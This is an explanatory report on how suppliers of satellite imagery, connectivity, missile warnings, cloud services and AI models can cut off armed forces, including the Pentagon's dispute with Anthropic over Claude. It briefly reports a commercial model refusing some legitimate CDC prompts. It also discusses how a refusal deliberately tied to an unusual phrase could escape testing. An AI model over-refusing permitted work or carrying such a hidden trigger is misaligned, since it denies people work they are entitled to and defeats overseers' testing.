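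Other suppliers could replace some of the pictures. The French government said it would continue to share its own intelligence. Ukraine also had access to radar satellites run by the Finnish company ICEYE. A Ukrainian charity had first bought this access for the army in 2022. Radar works at night and through cloud, although its pictures are harder to interpret than photographs. Allies were less free to share American intelligence, because governments usually share secrets on condition that the recipient asks before passing them on.

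In January 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said that France was now providing two thirds of Ukraine's intelligence. He did not explain how he had measured this, and a share of the total is a poor guide to whether France could replace the most important items. On 13 October that year, Ukraine was still receiving American satellite pictures and data on targets inside Russia, according to a BBC report cited in 24 Канал's *США продолжают предоставлять Украине разведывательные данные по 4 направлениям* (2026).

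### Pictures withheld during the Iran war

Planet Labs, a Californian company, photographs most of the Earth's land every day. In March 2026, early in the American and Israeli war with Iran, it began delaying the release of new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict areas by 96 hours. It later extended the delay to 14 days. Reuters reported that Planet told customers on 4 April that it would withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely. The restriction covered pictures going back to 9 March, and Planet expected it to last until the war ended.

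Planet said it made the change because the US government had asked imagery companies to, and did not mention a directive under its licence. Such a request is hard to refuse, because the government also licenses the company's satellites and buys its pictures. Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it about the matter, but it had its own limits on who could order or buy pictures of places where American and allied forces were operating.

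Planet said it delayed its images to prevent adversaries from using them to attack the United States and its allies. Iran could have used a fresh image to see whether a missile had hit an air base and decide whether to fire another. A 96-hour delay would make this much harder and would hide aircraft and ships until most of them had moved. It would do little to protect a runway or a fuel depot, whose position Iran already knew.

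Much of the burden fell on journalists, researchers and aid groups, who use the same archive to check government claims about damage. At first Planet exempted pictures of Iran itself from the delay, so the public could see damage there promptly but had to wait four days to see damage at American bases in the Gulf. This made military sense, but it also spared Washington some embarrassment. Authorised government users kept immediate access. Under the indefinite restriction, Planet offered to release some pictures case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest, which left the company to decide what qualified.

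It is not known how much the restrictions hampered Iran, which could have turned to suppliers outside American control. In April 2025 the US State Department had accused Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, of supporting attacks by the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, on American interests. Newsrooms could also buy pictures from European companies, but few competitors photograph as much of the Earth as often as Planet does.

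### How a missile warning reaches Kyiv

Missile warnings involve many of the same steps as satellite images, but those steps must be completed within a few minutes. American satellites in the Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of a missile's engine at launch. Marc DeVore of the think tank Chatham House says in The Straits Times' *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (2026) that Europe has "nothing equivalent".

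NV's *Allies gave no warning on 11 PM Kyiv ballistic strike* (2026) describes what happens next. Ukraine's partners send the launch data to the Ukrainian Air Force, whose central command post processes and verifies it before anyone sounds the sirens. A simple formula shows how little time this leaves. Ignoring air resistance and the time the engine burns, a missile launched at 45 degrees towards a target at distance R flies for

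t = √(2R/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a launcher 300 km from Kyiv this gives 247 seconds, or about four minutes. Somebody walking at 1.5 metres per second could cover 370 metres in that time, perhaps enough to reach a metro station. If detection, transmission and checking use up three of the four minutes, the same person can cover only about 90 metres. A real missile on a flatter path may arrive sooner.

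Ukraine has radars and electronic sensors that can detect some launches without American help. On the night of 18 October, when no warning came from its partners, the Air Force used its own information to post an alert on Telegram. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said people had roughly a minute's notice both in that strike and in a later one, when the partners did send a warning. If he was right, the American warning gave civilians no extra time in the later strike. It could still have helped air defence crews by confirming the threat and showing them where to look.

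### The threat and the missed warnings of October 2026

On 12 October, CNN reported, citing two European officials, that the Trump administration had warned it might suspend intelligence sharing unless Ukraine stopped its long-range strikes on Russian energy sites (NV, *Trump administration threatens to cut intelligence sharing and weapons sales to Ukraine*, 2026). The administration also threatened to stop European governments from buying American weapons for Ukraine. Zelensky confirmed the intelligence threat the next day but told the American broadcaster PBS that Washington had not yet carried it out (NV, *Zelenskyy confirms Washington threatened to halt intelligence sharing*, 2026).

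By then Kyiv had already suffered one strike without warning. The missed warnings that officials described in detail fell on three nights:

| Night | Strike without a partner warning | Strikes with one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October | Five ballistic missiles at 22:10 | None reported |
| 13–14 October | First wave of a larger attack | Three later waves |
| 18–19 October | Strike at about 23:00 | Strike at about 03:00 |

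The first two rows come from h.ua's *У ніч на 14 жовтня Україна не отримала попередження* (2026). On 13–14 October Russia fired 39 missiles on ballistic paths and 128 drones, and Ukraine stopped 115 of the drones but only four of the missiles. Some people got phone alerts just before or during the explosions. At least three people died in Kyiv. The missing warning may have led to deaths, but Ukraine received warnings of three of the four waves and still stopped very few missiles, so a lack of interceptors was probably the larger problem for air defence.

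Trump told reporters on 13 October that the United States was still sharing intelligence with Ukraine and that "we help them" (Talcott 2026, *Trump mulls intelligence-sharing with Ukraine*). The Straits Times gives the date as 14 October, but Talcott's article had already appeared early that morning. His statement does not settle whether launch warnings had stopped, because the United States could have kept sharing images and target data without them.

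Ukrainian officials disagreed about the cause. The foreign ministry attributed the failure on 12 October to the type of missile Russia had used, according to KP.UA's *Зеленський підтвердив, що Україна не отримала попередження від партнерів про запуск балістики*. This is possible, since a smaller engine that burns briefly gives a satellite less heat to detect. *Zelensky Says Ukraine’s Backers Didn’t Provide Early Warning on Russian Missile Launch* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that others pointed to earlier launches the United States and its allies had missed. A day later, officials thought Washington had stopped sharing some important intelligence, and they blamed the Pentagon, according to *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (Livingstone, 2026). Starshield had begun cutting out on fast-moving drones that same night, which must have made a coincidence harder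 to believe.

On 18 October Zelensky told American television that the US had "deblocked" intelligence sharing after three days. Secretary of State Rubio replied the next day, "There has been no pause" (The New Indian Express, *Rubio says no pause in US intel sharing with Ukraine*, 2026). He pointed instead to a software problem in Ukraine's early-warning system a few nights earlier (Katola, *Kyiv gets no warning of the first of two Russian ballistic waves*, 2026). Hours after Zelensky announced that the warnings were back, another failed to arrive. Ihnat blamed "certain technical reasons" and said specialists from both sides were working on the problem.

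On 20 October, Zelensky again announced that US ballistic missile warnings had been restored. *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that this followed a week of attacks without advance notice. On 25 October he said the system was working in full, according to *Зеленский рассказал, возобновили ли США предупреждения об ударах российскими баллистическими ракетами* (24 Канал, 2026).

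These accounts are hard to reconcile. A complete suspension of three days or a week would not explain why Ukraine received warnings of three waves on 14 October. Warnings that come and go within one night look more like a software or data-link fault, and Ihnat, who had no obvious reason to protect Washington, gave a technical explanation for the failure on the 19th. But Zelensky's word "deblocked" implies that someone in the United States had made a decision, and the failures began within days of an explicit threat to cause them. An official could also have ordered a short suspension between the two technical failures. The public evidence establishes that the threat was made and that warnings were missed, but not that the threat led to the missed warnings.

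The uncertainty may have increased the pressure on Kyiv, because once Washington had made the threat, Ukraine had to treat every fault as a possible punishment. Even so, Kyiv resumed striking refineries before Zelensky said the warnings had returned.

### How long old data stays useful

A bridge photographed a month ago is almost certainly still in the same place, but a truck-mounted launcher may leave within minutes of firing. At 50 km/h, the launcher could be anywhere within 50 km after one hour, an area of up to 7,900 square kilometres. After two hours, the area is four times as large. The figures below are rough estimates.

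| Data | How long it stays useful | Effect of a week without new data |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a bridge or refinery | Months or years | Little, except that nobody can check damage from new strikes |
| Picture of trenches or supply dumps | Days to weeks | Attackers waste some ammunition on abandoned positions |
| Picture of aircraft at a base | Hours to days | Attackers no longer know which aircraft are there |
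| Picture of a mobile launcher | Minutes to hours | Old pictures are useless for targeting |
| Warning of a missile launch | Minutes | Every attack that week may come as a surprise |

An army can prepare for losing satellite imagery by downloading pictures of every bridge, depot and airfield it might want to attack. Missile warnings can't be collected in advance because each one depends on detecting a launch, so the only way to prepare for losing them is to have a second source. Hoffmann (2026), in *U.S. Space-Based Ballistic Missile Early Warning and Ukraine*, expects that Europe will not be able to replace the American early-warning satellites before the 2030s.

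Restoring access also makes up for more of the loss with satellite images than with launch warnings. Maxar's satellites kept working in March 2025, so Ukrainian analysts who regained their accounts could see what had happened during the week they missed. Shutter control that stopped the satellites from taking pictures would have left a permanent gap in the archive. A launch warning that arrives after the missile is too late to protect people, though it can help investigators work out where the missile came from.

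## Cloud services and AI models withdrawn from militaries

Armed forces also store and analyse intelligence on computers that belong to commercial companies. A company can close an army's cloud account, as the American mapping agency closed Ukraine's imagery accounts, and the army may then lose its own files as well as imagery supplied by others. Microsoft used this power against an Israeli military intelligence unit in September 2025. In 2026 the US Department of Defense banned Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic, arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war. Anthropic had never done so, and much of the dispute was about whether it could.

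### What a cloud provider can see and stop

A cloud provider rents out storage and computing power in its data centres. Customers reach both through the control plane, the software that checks logins, starts and stops machines, and measures what each customer uses. Whoever runs the control plane can shut a customer out without reading any of the customer's files.

In an ordinary commercial cloud account, the provider owns the machines and runs the software that manages them. It can see who pays, which services they use, how much data they store and in which data centre. It could usually read the files too, unless the customer encrypts them and keeps the keys. Encryption protects stored data better than data in use, because most programs must decrypt data before working on it. The provider can cut the customer off by suspending the subscription.

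National and regional cloud arrangements keep data in a particular place, such as Microsoft's offer to keep AI data processing within Europe. This may satisfy privacy law, but the provider can still cut off service if it runs the control plane. Microsoft could disable the Israeli unit's service even though the unit stored data in the Netherlands. A cloud region run by a local company offers more protection, because a foreign government would have to win over that company or cut off its software updates.

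In a disconnected installation, the customer runs the control plane on its own premises. Microsoft's *Disconnected operations overview* says that Azure Local, the company's product for this, works without any link to its public cloud but offers only some of the usual services. Microsoft says the customer owns the hardware and controls how it is secured and updated. The company then has no account to suspend, but it can withhold new software, technical help and perhaps licence renewals. Microsoft (2026) promises to support the email and document servers in its disconnected package until at least 2035, although American export controls could prevent it from doing so for a foreign army.

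| Arrangement | What the provider can see | What it can stop | Rough time to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial account | Account details and usage, and any files the customer has not encrypted with its own keys | Logins, computing and storage | Minutes |
| National region | Much the same, unless a local company runs it | Much the same, unless a local company refuses | Minutes to days |
| Disconnected installation | Only what the customer sends | Updates, help and new licences | Months |

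### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store millions of ordinary phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. The newspaper had investigated jointly with +972 Magazine and Local Call, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). The unit collected the calls with its own resources, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*. On 15 August Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use.

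In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees on 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the reviewers had examined only the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and not the unit's files. The records supported parts of The Guardian's report, showing that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services as well as Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft therefore disabled certain subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

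Smith admitted that some of The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. The company could stop the service at any time but had promised not to check what its customer was storing, so it acted only after journalists published the story. A military using such a provider may keep its service for years and then lose it because of a leak.

Most of Microsoft's relationship with the Israeli military continued. Smith wrote that the company would keep providing cybersecurity services to Israel. A campaigner from the protest group No Azure for Apartheid complained that "the vast majority" of Microsoft's contract with the Israeli military remained, according to TechYes' *Microsoft block israeli military cloud ai services palestine protests*, a repost of a Verge article. The group wanted Microsoft to go further, but its description is consistent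 with Smith's announcement that one unit would lose "a set of services".

The unit may not have lost its recordings either. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to move them to Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so the plan is unconfirmed. The unit had 50 days between the first article and Smith's announcement, enough time for a single connection carrying 10 gigabits a second to move more than five petabytes (five million gigabytes). If Microsoft had cut the service without warning, the unit might have lost the whole archive.

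### Where an AI model runs

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A computer with the weights and suitable software can run the model without contacting the company that trained it, so the vendor's power over a model in use depends on who holds the running copy.

Many customers use a model through the vendor's interface, which sends each request, or prompt, to computers the vendor controls. The vendor can read the prompts, block some of them, close the account or swap in a different model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Safeguards designed for the public can also unintentionally interfere with government work. In 2025 the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with its partners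 to fix the problem.

A third party such as a cloud company can run the model instead. The US military has used Claude this way since March 2025, in a version for national security users called Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the arrangement in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling on the dispute between Anthropic and the government. Anthropic supplied the model to the department or one of its main contractors and could not see the prompts. A monitoring program scored the prompts for risk but could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

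A customer can also keep a model's weights on its own computers. Microsoft now lets "qualified customers" run large models on their own premises, according to ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials*. The customer needs enough chips, skilled staff, and a vendor willing to hand over its weights. Makers of the strongest models have reason to refuse, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model too.

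A vendor can restrict a military's use of an AI model in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can forbid a use by contract, but the model will still do the forbidden task if somebody asks. It can train the model to refuse, and because that training is part of the weights, it remains in every copy, even on a computer with no outside connection. It can also switch off or change a model that is already running, but this requires access to the running copy.

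| Where the model runs | Forbid a use by contract | Train the model to refuse | Switch off or change a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own computers | Yes, and the vendor can look for breaches | Yes, and it can install a retrained model at any time | Yes |
| A third party's computers | Yes, but the vendor may not see breaches | Yes, in each version it delivers | Only if the third party gives it access or acts on its request |
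| The customer's own computers | Yes, but the vendor cannot see breaches | Yes, in each version it delivers, though the customer may be able to train the refusal out | No |

Training a model to refuse certain tasks is like fitting a weapon with a lock that needs no radio link, because the vendor must decide before delivery what the product will not do. Refusal training is less precise, however. A lock can check a date or position exactly, but a model must infer from a prompt's wording whether a task is forbidden, so it may refuse a harmless request or accept a forbidden one.

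### The argument over "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's policy for military customers allowed the use of Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had accepted these limits, and it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace the limits with a clause allowing "all lawful uses".

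Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said no vendor would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

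Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He wrote that Anthropic's terms of service would never outweigh the safety of American troops, though in October he would cite Starshield's terms of service when asked about the limits on Ukraine. The government later conceded that no statute supported his ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

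The formal designation is dated 3 March. It allows the department to exclude a company's products from sensitive systems because somebody might tamper with them. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that the US government had never before applied it to an American company. Hegseth relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief, so the company challenged him in two courts.

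### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the government's case in a four-page memo, warning that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during military operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The operation was reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use.

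On 17 March Michael told the California court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a sworn reply, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, said the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was running on the department's systems. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the department test before letting it replace the old one.

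In his next statement, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". Ramasamy works for Anthropic, but the government and its contractors run the systems and could easily have shown that he was wrong. Anthropic therefore very likely could not switch off or change Claude Gov while it was in use. The cloud provider probably could have, though Michael's memo was about Anthropic.

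The argument about new versions is stronger, because Anthropic decides how to train each one and no test can cover everything a soldier might ask. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in 10,000 requests of a certain kind. Testers who try 1,000 such requests have only about a 10% chance of seeing a refusal (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and they would need to try about 30,000 for a 95% chance. If a vendor had deliberately tied the refusal to one unusual phrase, testers would probably never find it. The department could keep the old version while it ran more tests, but it would go without the new version's improvements during that time.

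However, every vendor's models carry this risk. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether it could trust the company. Joel Thayer (2026) defended the government on this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor creates uncertainty in military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a vital product.

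Thayer's point is strongest if Anthropic wanted a say in individual operations. Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to phone them for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. A commander could hardly wait for permission during a missile attack. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits and could not directly see how the department used Claude. A commander who ignored the contract might have faced a legal dispute later, but Anthropic could not have stopped the model from working during the attack.

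### Two courts, two laws

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

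Lin thought two of the government's own actions were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin added that the department remained free to choose another vendor.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that this law does not require a bad motive,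 so Anthropic's good intentions made no difference.

Anthropic had told the judges that it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The D.C. Circuit decided that the power to train the next version was enough, so it did not disagree with Lin's court about whether Anthropic could turn Claude off. It said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

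By this reasoning, almost any AI vendor could qualify as a risk, since all of them shape their models by training. Judge Karen Henderson objected similarly in her dissent, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In her view, the law was aimed at deception, and Anthropic had been open about its limits. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, finding that the department had excluded it for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. That refusal explains why the department wanted another vendor, but it is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the government could simply decline to buy the product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*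 (2026).

### The position in late 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, since it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The government was also expected to appeal Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

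A victory for Anthropic might not bring Claude back to military systems, because the department has been replacing it. In early March the department gave itself 180 days, until around the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described the migration as nearly finished. Civilian agencies moved much faster in the spring, and Treasury staff lost access within about a week. The military probably took longer partly because contractors had built Claude into other products.

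Six months is a useful guide to how long an army might need to replace an AI model it relies on, even with other American vendors ready to supply one. The department had that long because it chose when to leave and Anthropic offered to help with the move. A foreign army that used a model through an American vendor's interface could lose access within minutes.

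## How armed forces reduce a supplier's hold

The Pentagon could replace Claude with another American model, but Ukraine had no second supplier ready when its Starshield links slowed in October 2026. The Straits Times reported the next day that Europe had no ready-made alternative that soldiers could attach to their drones. Armed forces can prepare for a cut-off by finding a second supplier, owning the technology, keeping stocks and fallbacks, or negotiating a stronger contract. Negotiating a stronger contract is the cheapest option, but it would have helped Ukraine the least.

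### A second satellite network

Europe's only large alternative to Starlink is OneWeb, a Franco-British satellite network run by Eutelsat. *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026) compares the two and describes the networks that might follow. The Starlink satellite count comes from *Ukraine May Have Found Its Starlink Replacement* (Axe, 2026).

| Network | Satellites | User terminal | Date of service |
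|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink | More than 10,000 | Small enough for a drone | Now |
| OneWeb | More than 600 | Up to $10,000; the portable military model weighs about 9 kg | Now |
| IRIS², the European Union's planned network | 348 planned | None yet | First launch expected in 2029 |
| ICEYE and Nokia's planned network | Not announced | Not announced | First launch expected in 2028 |

OneWeb has roughly one-sixteenth as many satellites as Starlink. It offers guaranteed bandwidth, but Christian von der Ropp, a satellite consultant, told Reuters that its decade-old design limits its capacity. He also said that switching from Starlink would mean replacing thousands of terminals, because they cannot connect to OneWeb.

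Weight is a bigger obstacle than price to replacing Starlink terminals with OneWeb ones. Replacing the 3,000 terminals that had Starshield access in 2024 would cost up to $30 million at $10,000 each, which Ukraine's allies could afford. Replacing all 200,000 Starlink terminals in the country would cost up to $2 billion. Even the portable OneWeb model weighs about eight times as much as the Starlink Mini that Ukraine's Hornet drones carry, so manufacturers would need to build larger drones or wait for a lighter terminal.

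Geostationary satellites could also serve as a backup, though they are better suited to command posts than to piloting fast drones. Eutelsat offered Ukraine capacity on its geostationary satellites in 2025. They orbit 35,786 km up, so video from a drone takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach its pilot, and the pilot's command takes at least as long to return. A drone flying at 400 km/h covers 53 metres during that round trip, which makes it very hard to steer into another aircraft. If a OneWeb satellite 1,200 km up relayed the signals, the drone would cover less than 2 metres.

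Ukraine had a chance to prepare a backup for Starlink in April 2025. Eutelsat's chief executive at the time, Eva Berneke, hoped to get 5,000 to 10,000 OneWeb terminals into the country, perhaps "within weeks", according to Techdirt's *Germany, Ukraine Start Ramping Up Use Of European Starlink Alternative* (2025). Germany was paying for Eutelsat's service there. But Berneke said it made no sense to stop using Starlink while it worked, as Fidelity's *Exclusive-Germany funds Eutelsat internet in Ukraine as Musk tensions rise* reports.

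The European Union has been slow too. It launched the IRIS² satellite communications project in 2022, with a planned investment of more than €10 billion, mostly from public funds, according to Worldcrunch. In August 2026 the Luxembourg operator SES signed a deal worth nearly €1 billion for the German company OHB to build some of the satellites, according to Militarnyi's *IRIS² Satellite Communications Project Secures First €1 Billion Contract* (2026).

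GOVSATCOM, which pools satellites that European governments already have, was supposed to help sooner. A French member of the European Parliament told Euronews (2025) that from June 2025 it could make up for a lost Starlink signal in Ukraine. In November 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Ukraine should get access from 2027 (Vivdych, 2026, *EU defense commissioner*), at least a year and a half after the date the French member gave.

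OneWeb does not free Europe from SpaceX either. When Russia invaded Ukraine, OneWeb lost its Russian launches and had to turn to SpaceX, its American competitor. Eutelsat now needs to replace OneWeb's ageing satellites, and it planned to launch the first 32 on a SpaceX rocket on 30 November 2026, according to SatNews' *Eutelsat Prepares 32 OneWeb Renewal Satellites for Nov. 30 SpaceX Launch* (2026). *Successful Start to OneWeb Refresh* (Miller, 2026) reports that they reached orbit a week late, on 7 December.

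Launching all 669 satellites in the programme, 32 at a time, would take 21 flights. SpaceX could fly that many in about two months, since the launch reported in *SpaceX launches 32 internet satellites to orbit* (Wall, 2026) was its 128th Falcon 9 flight of the year. European rockets fly much less often.

Depending on SpaceX for launches is still much safer than depending on it for the connection, because SpaceX cannot take back a satellite it has launched. If it refused further launches, OneWeb would keep working while its older satellites wore out, giving Eutelsat time to find other rockets. Washington also has some commercial influence over Eutelsat, which won a $60 million US Space Force contract in November (Parsonson, 2026, *Eutelsat Wins $60 Million US Space Force Contract*). Unlike SpaceX, though, Eutelsat does not answer to the American government for its whole network.

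### What Ukraine and its allies did after October 2026

On 22 October the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia signed a letter of intent with Ukraine's defence ministry to explore a satellite communications system that Ukraine would control. The companies promise that customers will own the satellites, ground equipment and terminals. The letter is not an order and includes no price or delivery date.

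Five days later the Ukrainian company HIMERA and Denmark's GomSpace announced that they had successfully tested OBRIA NANO, the first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network. SpaceX had launched the satellite on 1 October, before the speed cap, so it wasn't a response to the cap.

A single satellite in low orbit cannot provide a continuous connection. If a terminal only works with satellites at least 25 degrees above the horizon, a satellite 550 km up is usable from one place for at most about four and a half minutes per pass. Keeping one in view of Ukraine at all times would take roughly 100 to 200 satellites, depending on their orbits. Each would spend most of its time over other countries, so sharing a network with allies would make more sense for Ukraine than paying for one alone.

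Ukraine may also have adopted an Israeli satellite system for its strikes on Russian refineries, though Axe's evidence is a social media post. If the post is right, the system fills a gap that existed before October, because Starlink does not work inside Russia. It would also give Israel a say over some of Ukraine's most important strikes.

The Starlink slowdown also led Wild Hornets, which builds interceptor drones, to begin rethinking its air-launched models. Its spokesman said companies that relied more on Starlink were worried (Vivdych, 2026, *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*).

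Ukraine's allies have mostly turned to their own long-term projects. Germany is developing a military constellation and planned to put a €6.7 billion military space package to its parliament, according to *Germany Plans €6.7 Billion Military Space Package for Parliament* (SatNews, 2026). Canada is backing Telesat Lightspeed with a contract worth CA$2.3 billion, and *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes the network as a possible reserve for Kyiv. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026) describes a split between Ukraine's immediate needs and its allies' plans.

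Russia shows that a country can field a partial replacement once its own programme is far enough along. By early November, nine months after its troops lost Starlink, Russia was using its new Rassvet satellites for military communications over Ukraine, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026). Russia had only a little over 30 of these satellites in orbit in late October, so the service probably has long gaps.

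### Owning the data, the software or the satellites

Armed forces can also reduce a vendor's power by buying the rights to a weapon's technical data, such as its drawings, repair instructions and software interfaces. Limited rights may let a force do its own repairs, while broader rights let it hire a competing company and share the data with it.

The US Air Force regrets not buying more of these rights for the F-35. The Pentagon signed the original deal under an approach called Total System Performance, in which the contractor would own the programme for the jet's whole life. It did not obtain the rights to Lockheed Martin's maintenance data. In 2023 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, called this "acquisition malpractice" that created "a perpetual monopoly" (Losey, 2025, *Allvin*).

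The air force sought a different arrangement for the F-47, the fighter Boeing is developing. General David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, told senators in May 2025 that the government had guided the jet's reference architecture, the plan for how its parts and software fit together. "We own the mission systems," he said, and other companies could "come in and play" while the air force controlled the upgrades. Kendall had earlier promised that the design would be modular, so a new supplier could replace one part of a system without rebuilding the rest.

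Allvin was defending a contract his service had recently signed, and the F-47 has not entered service, so the arrangement is untested. But the air force was right to negotiate early. Before a government chooses a fighter, it can use competition between companies to get better terms. Afterwards, only one company can sell it the missing data, as the Pentagon has found with the F-35. Owning the design also costs money every year, because the government must employ enough engineers to use it.

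These rights would do little for a foreign buyer. If the US government owned the F-47's data, Boeing would have less power over an exported jet, but the government would have at least as much as before. The buyer would have to negotiate its own rights, as Israel did for its F-35I.

Owning satellites outright gives more protection. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, sold Russia its five Yamal communications satellites years before the invasion of Ukraine, according to Supercluster. Russian troops used them for basic communications after losing Starlink. Europe could refuse to sell Russia more satellites, but it had no operator it could order to switch off those already in orbit.

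### Stocks and fallbacks

Spare parts are the simplest thing to store. The 40-jet fleet in the earlier example needs nine spares a month to keep its 18 flyable F-35s in the air, so a six-month stock would be 54. In practice an air force would need more, because it can't predict which parts will fail. It would also need an exception from the programme's shared parts pool.

Nobody can store a live connection, so the alternative is a different way to reach the drone. Ordinary radio works without an outside operator, but the curve of the Earth limits its range. If two antennas are h₁ and h₂ metres above flat ground, the greatest distance between them in kilometres is about

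4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

A pilot with a 10-metre mast can reach a drone flying at 100 metres from up to 54 km away. A relay drone circling at 1,000 metres over friendly territory could reach the same drone from 171 km away. In theory, that would cover most of the flights of up to 200 km that Ukraine makes using Starshield. Hills and weak transmitters shorten the range, and the enemy can jam the link or shoot down the relay. A force with suitable drones and radios can set up relays within weeks, but it has to keep a relay in the air for as long as it wants the link.

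Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because their video and commands travel through a thin glass cable that unwinds as they fly. Typical models reach 10 to 20 km, so the cable can replace a satellite link near the front but not for strikes on distant depots. These drones also cannot serve as interceptors, because the spool adds weight and the cable can snag. Much of the fibre comes from China, which could restrict exports, but an army can stockpile it.

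Onboard autonomy lets a drone continue without a link. A drone flying at 120 km/h covers about 330 to 670 metres during a 10- to 20-second interruption like those in October. If it could hold its course and keep tracking the target, many of those interruptions would do little harm. Interceptors are harder to automate because they have to find a small, fast target in a large area of sky, although ground radar can guide them close to it.

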